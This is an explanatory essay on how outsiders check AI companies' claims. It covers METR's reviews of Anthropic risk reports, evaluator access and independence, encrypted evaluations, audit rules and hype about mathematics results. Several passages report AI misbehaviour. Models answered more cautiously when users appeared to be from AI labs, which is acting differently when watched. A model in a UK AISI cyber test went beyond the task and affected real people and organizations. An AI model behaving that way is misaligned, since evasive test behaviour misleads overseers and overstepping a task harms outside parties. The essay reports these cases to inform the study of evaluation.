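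Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They accepted the low risk rating but rejected much of the argument for it. Their best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

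After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This finding is especially hard to weigh because the examples are still secret and readers have to take the reviewers' word for it. But it is more believable than praise would be, because it goes against the interest of the company that granted the access.

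In November, METR published two documents based on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from this second document, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

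The next table compares these terms with those of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's statements, gives some of the pilot study's terms.

| METR publication | What METR saw | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study, spring 2026 | Internal models with their reasoning, and private evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Approved which private evidence appeared | Nothing important, except where noted |
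| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| Research assessment, November | Extensive private data from Anthropic | Could redact private information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Deeper access made METR better informed, but not its readers. In October, METR had seen relatively little and could publish all of its review. By November it had seen a great deal, but it had to ask readers to accept conclusions without the main evidence for them. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell which conclusions they are taking on trust.

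### Access, evidence and independence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that evaluators' new access to companies produces useful results, since access alone doesn't guarantee them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given none. He told Scientific American, in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors mainly need access to people.

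Ajeya Cotra, one of the three METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, worries about conclusions that rest on an evaluator's private judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims because most are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to rely on the investigators' judgement on difficult questions.

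Publishing the evidence would also let rival companies copy safety practices that work and let outside scientists join the debate about standards. Cotra's strongest reason seems to be that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell careful evaluators from friendly ones, and companies can pick the friendly ones. She concedes that redactions and limited time make full transparency impossible, and that the Hugging Face report omitted the investigators' prompts and code. By her standard, METR's October review does fairly well, but its November assessment does poorly, mostly because of what Anthropic removed.

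Other critics doubt that the testers are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and argues that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". These are good reasons not to let one group do all the checking. But the ties did not stop METR from publishing its judgement that Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate, in a review Anthropic could have vetoed.

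Payment creates a similar problem. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free API use from several of the companies. For larger-scale audits, Brundage has suggested pooled industry money, or a rule that companies can pay for auditors but not choose them. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have the Frontier Model Forum start a common fund so that evaluators don't depend on a single customer. But the Forum is an industry body, so the companies would still have to give up control over who gets the money.

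Short deadlines weaken a test even if the testers are independent. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run in 1,000. A team with time for 200 runs has an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once. With 3,000 runs, the chance is 95%. Finding nothing in a short test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no rare dangerous behaviour. A longer test also gives the team time to find its own setup errors.

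Giving testers more time won't help if the model behaves differently for them. In August the research group Transluce varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be from an AI laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but that newer models' visible reasoning no longer does.

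The US government has been more secretive about its testing than most evaluators. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. On 9 September a coalition of advocates urged President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It has an obvious reason to hide the test questions, but it is harder to see why it should hide what kinds of ability it tests for or what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

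### Why some secrecy is reasonable

A version without safeguards is dangerous. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had disabled the safeguards and deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. AISI published an account of the incident and no longer leaves internet access on by default. If experienced government testers can have such an accident, a company would be reckless to give the same version to anyone who wanted to repeat their result.

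Detailed results can also help attackers. Participants at a meeting that UK AISI summarized saw a tension between being open about methods and making dangerous abilities harder for others to reproduce. They thought this mattered less for harmless abilities, such as those that public benchmarks measure. A company therefore has little security reason to restrict a re-test of its mathematics score.

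Deeper access also puts trade secrets at risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can work out parts of a model's architecture from its word probabilities, and that evaluators who visit several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. They think temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site reading rooms, which other industries already use, can address most of these risks.

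### Reproduction or trusted testimony

AISI and METR mostly test models on their own tasks, so they are not reproducing an announced score in the ACM's sense. They could reproduce one if the company gave them the exact model, prompts and code behind it, but everyone else would still have to rely on the testers' statement that they had done so.

Such testimony can be very good evidence, depending on who gives it and what they were free to report. Readers can judge it better if the testers state which version they tested, what level of access they had, how long they had it, and what the company removed. METR's redaction statements are a useful model. Early shared protocols include AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a set of reporting principles from the Canadian government department ISED.

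A second team helps most when it would make different mistakes. Suppose each of two teams has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If both would miss it for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it recognizes a test, the chance stays at 20%. Irregular's work guards against a fault in AISI's network, but both teams got their models from OpenAI, so neither test would reveal a mismatch between the tested and released versions like the one with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena.

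### Checking a score without seeing the model

Computer scientists are trying to replace some of this trust with technical guarantees. In August 2026, Google let AVERI test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing AVERI's questions or revealing the model's weights. They used a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running.

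Google and AVERI first had to agree on the code. Google then supplied encrypted weights, and AVERI supplied encrypted questions from an unused set belonging to the benchmark organization MLCommons. The enclave would run only after both sides had approved, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Each side's code also contained secrets, so the system let them hide sections that called only approved functions with no network access. AVERI could accept code it couldn't read, knowing the code couldn't send the questions out. A private benchmark can therefore stay private even when someone runs it on a closed model.

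The pilot did not fully meet its design. MINT reports that some of Google's code remained outside the inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. Google DeepMind (2026) called the pilot the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model, but that label overstates Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025 that fits on one chip. Nobody published the model's score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

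An enclave could also tie a published score to a particular model. The company would publish a fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The attestation would then state that the model with this fingerprint got this score on these questions. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that also lets users verify that the model answering them passed the audit. If Arena and Meta had used such a system for Llama 4, developers could have seen at once that they were downloading a different model from the one that got the score.

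Zero-knowledge proofs would require even less trust, because readers would not have to rely on a chip maker or a cloud provider. A company could use one to prove mathematically that the fingerprinted model gave certain answers, without revealing anything else about the weights. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools must become more efficient on large computations before companies can use them routinely. Such a proof also would not show that the test was good or that the questions had stayed out of the training data.

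### The promised auditors

Outside checks are becoming an obligation in some places. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define "appropriate". To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access. The lowest, for minor updates, provides text and minimal information, and the highest, for major leaps in ability, provides full access to the model's internals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance that an audit could provide.

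In the United States, companies made voluntary commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies will have to choose auditors before knowing the standards.

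An Illinois law goes further on publication. From January 2028, companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must commission independent audits and publish summaries of them. These compliance audits check whether a developer has followed its safety obligations, so a developer could pass one even if no outsider has rerun the benchmarks behind its advertised scores.

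## Publicity, press releases and scientific merit

Most people learn about an AI result from a company's announcement or a news story, well before any auditor or outside tester reports on it. Critics often dismiss such announcements as hype, which can mean that a claim is false, exaggerated, or just loudly promoted. A narrower and more useful definition of hype is a claim stated more strongly than its evidence allows.

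A claim can be hype in this sense and still prove true, just as a cautious claim can turn out to be wrong. Suppose a company tests a model on 10 problems of some kind, sees it solve 6, and announces that it can solve most such problems. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 26% to 88%, so the company doesn't yet know whether this is true. If the model later solves 620 out of 1,000 problems, the claim was true, but it was still hype when the company made it.

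### Exaggeration in health news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, investigated where exaggerated health news comes from. They collected 462 press releases about health-related studies that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal article behind each release, and 668 news stories that followed. They coded how strongly each text stated the findings. For claims about causes they used a seven-point scale, on which "wine is associated with cancer" is two points below "wine might increase cancer risk" and four points below "wine increases cancer risk". They counted a release or news story as exaggerated if it scored higher than the journal article.

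| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release was exaggerated | Share of news stories when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim about a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger conclusion about people from animal or laboratory work | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The researchers expressed these differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For claims about causes, the ratio is

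(0.81 / 0.19) / (0.18 / 0.82) ≈ 19,

close to the 19.7 they calculated from the unrounded data (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 51).

That strong association doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories. Some findings are easy to overstate, and a journalist who never read the release might exaggerate them in the same way as the person who wrote it. Sumner and colleagues think the releases are the main source of the exaggeration, because other research shows that journalists rely heavily on them. The measure is also limited because it compares claims with the journal article, which may itself be exaggerated or too cautious, rather than with the underlying evidence.

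Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage. News outlets picked up 57% of the releases that overstated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Releases with a caveat about causes may have received more coverage than those without one, although few included one. But if the exaggerated releases described less newsworthy studies, the exaggeration could still have increased their coverage.

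*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), a later paper by the same group, studied press releases from prominent journals. According to *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, which examined a German medical journal's news pages, 23% of the press releases in the 2016 study exaggerated advice and 21% exaggerated causes. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that causal overstatements became less common after the 2014 study, though the timing alone doesn't show that the study caused the decline.

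Sumner and colleagues assigned most of the responsibility to the scientists, who usually help draft the releases and approve them. That matters for AI too, because company researchers often announce results themselves on social media. The 2014 study could compare every university release with a peer-reviewed article, but many AI announcements have no such article, so anyone coding them in this way would need to find something else to compare them with.

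### Peer review and open posting

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, see this as a shift from science to what they call corporate "science". They were replying to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. They argued in part that models such as GPT-4 are products, which companies describe in press releases and preprints (papers posted online without peer review), so the usual checks never happen. They compare a company to a used-car dealer, who also has a reason to make the product look good. A car buyer in the United States can at least get a history report from the firm Carfax, but they point out that no such service exists for language models.

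Kodner and colleagues are right about the incentive, but their comparison is less apt than it was in 2023. Testers such as Epoch AI and ARC Prize now do some of the checking that Carfax does for used cars, and anyone who pays for a model can try it. Preprints are also normal in computer science, and Kodner and colleagues posted their own argument as one. Journal reviewers can't rerun a result on a secret model any more than other outsiders can, but they can press a company for answers, as *Nature*'s reviewers did when they asked DeepSeek about copying from OpenAI.

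Defenders of open posting can also argue that it draws faster and harsher scrutiny than a journal, where a few reviewers read a paper over several months. When a study seemed to show that GPT-4 had forgotten how to recognize primes, readers soon noticed that every number in the test was prime. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after posting them. But this scrutiny goes mostly to famous claims that outsiders can check. Few people volunteer to examine ordinary benchmark scores, and readers cannot verify claims about secret training data.

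### GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems

In October 2025, open scrutiny corrected an exaggerated claim within days. On October 12, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had "solved" one of Paul Erdős's problems by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The joke was accurate, since he was praising the model's literature search. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven more, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

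Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a much bigger claim. He wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that they had all been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. He called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports, and Weil deleted it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", according to The Decoder.

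Some critics then exaggerated in the other direction. Olson (2025), in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Bubeck had said from the start that the first solution was 20 years old, and Bloom described the model's output as references to existing work. The false claim of originality came from Weil. Much of the coverage overlooked how useful it is to find ten solutions that the list's curator had missed.

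The correction was quick because the claim was unusually easy to check. It concerned ten numbered problems on a public list, and the solutions were in print. Bloom, who knew the list best, saw the claim and didn't need access to GPT-5 to check it.

Newer models settled open Erdős problems in 2026, including the unit distance conjecture. Weil's post was still wrong, because people had already solved the ten problems it was about. But a reader who concluded from the episode that language models would never solve such problems would have been badly wrong too.

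### Two gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. In July 2025, 630 contestants in Australia had two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its language model had earned a gold-medal score. Both models solved the same five problems.

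| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Saturday 19 July | Monday 21 July |
| Score | 35 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |
| Who marked the proofs | Three former medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators, the contest's own markers |
| Model | Experimental general-purpose model | Version of Gemini Deep Think with extra training for proofs, worked solutions and general hints |
| Tools or internet | None | None |
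| Proofs published | Yes | Yes |

The models were probably more similar than they appear in the table. Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), a discussion thread among users of the proof assistant Lean, quotes posts in which OpenAI's Noam Brown said that his company had also collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data.

Much of the argument at the time was about manners. In *IMO 2025*, volunteer marker sragavan99 (2025) complained that a company had announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and that press coverage then shifted to the machines. Hassabis said Google had waited because the IMO's board had asked laboratories to hold their results until experts had verified them and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Brown replied that a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which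 it did. Willison (2025) reprinted both statements in the post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The statements are compatible if the organizers told the companies different things, which could easily have happened because OpenAI had not officially entered.

How the proofs were marked matters more to the claim. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Chen (2025), a coordinator, explains that coordinators usually start by writing a detailed marking scheme for each problem. Each country's team leader then argues for the students' marks, while the coordinators try to treat every country alike. OpenAI's medallists marked its proofs outside this process. Google announced that coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its results, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score.

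Some coordinators were unhappy with the word "officially". One recalls in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. sragavan99 tells a similar story and calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". Neither names the company, so their accounts don't show that Google's proofs were marked this way, but they leave some doubt about whether any AI proof went through the full marking process used for students' proofs.

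A score of 35 was the minimum for gold, so a strict marker who took one point off any of the five proofs would have reduced the medal to silver, though the mathematics would have been almost as impressive. Both companies posted their proofs, so readers didn't have to rely on either set of markers. One person who commented on the coordinator's account read both companies' answers to three of the problems and expected all of them to get full marks.

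Readers could not tell from the published proofs how the models had produced them. Luong and Lockhart (2025) note at the end of Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, that the IMO checked the answers but did not validate the system, the process or the model. Dolinar said the IMO could not verify how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The mathematician Emily Riehl, who quotes him in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, added that models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. This is like letting students work separately and hand in only the group's best answer.

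Companies could also choose whether to announce anything. The coordinator pointed out that the IMO publishes a student's mark even if it is zero, whereas no formal agreement governed the AI entries. A company whose model had solved only one problem could have kept quiet. Riehl reports that ByteDance did announce a result below gold, a silver-level score with four problems solved.

The narrow claim that each model wrote correct proofs for five of the six problems was well supported, but it was less informative than the excitement suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond them. Chen also found the first five surprisingly accessible, and 45 students tied on exactly 35 points. The proofs were correct, but they did not justify Bubeck's description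 of the result as a "moon landing moment".

### Forecasts that were too low

The record of recent AI forecasts suggests that publicity is not a reliable sign of error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that people who discounted the companies' predictions had the worse record. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's estimate, what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

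| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

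Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The error was largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as those in the Millennium Prize set, which carry a $1 million prize each, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

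Sceptics can also claim more than their evidence allows. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted "world-class mathematicians" made of software within a year. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, called this "pure fantasy" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* Todd lists Schmidt among the few people who foresaw the progress. Schmidt's phrase is vague, but "fantasy" is hard to reconcile with the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, both of which came in the next 12 months.

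AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, gives a less flattering record of what it considers the loudest predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, four had missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, a gold medal at the IMO, came true. Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, and picking the loudest ones favours extreme claims. The Ledger also counts predictions that come true late as misses, whereas Todd considers a leader's six-month forecast slightly too optimistic if the event takes 15 months.

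Todd's comparison has its own bias, because it relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue, where AI has moved fastest. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. A record of forecasts also cannot show how often companies exaggerate what a finished model can do. But a reader who dismissed every prediction from an AI company as sales talk would probably have been less accurate than one who believed the predictions and allowed an extra year.

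### The Fields medallists' objection

Mathematicians' complaints about publicity changed as the results improved. In June 2026, a group including Michael Harris of Columbia University published the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. Harris (2026) wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that optimists and pessimists alike worried about industry publicity that the media and some scientific publications repeated uncritically. According to The Next Web, the declaration advised policymakers, "Don't believe the hype", and warned that companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do.

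Three months later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The statement appeared on 11 September, a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. Peter Scholze, who had endorsed the Leiden Declaration, was among the 25. The medallists accept the companies' results and acknowledge that language models can now solve important open problems in several areas, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark.

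Liu Jia (2026), in the Chinese outlet Yicai, sets out the medallists' reasoning. Famous problems matter to mathematicians mainly as landmarks. In the past, solving one usually brought a new idea, which others then explained, simplified and eventually taught to students, sometimes over decades. Once companies compete to solve as many problems as possible, the number solved can rise without the understanding that used to come with each solution. The medallists also complain that companies rush out some solutions without writing them up properly, picking out what is new or citing earlier work.

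This charge differs from hype, because a company can announce a correct proof in measured words and still give the public the wrong idea of what it has contributed to mathematics. The statement had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), though the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers explained publicly why he had not signed.

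Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in one of those responses that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians may likewise have to interpret AI's proofs as a community.

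Nguyen is probably right that people can extract the ideas from a machine's proof later. But the group theorists produced their proof over decades, and other mathematicians could learn from it as it developed. Less than four weeks after the medallists' statement, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in one day.
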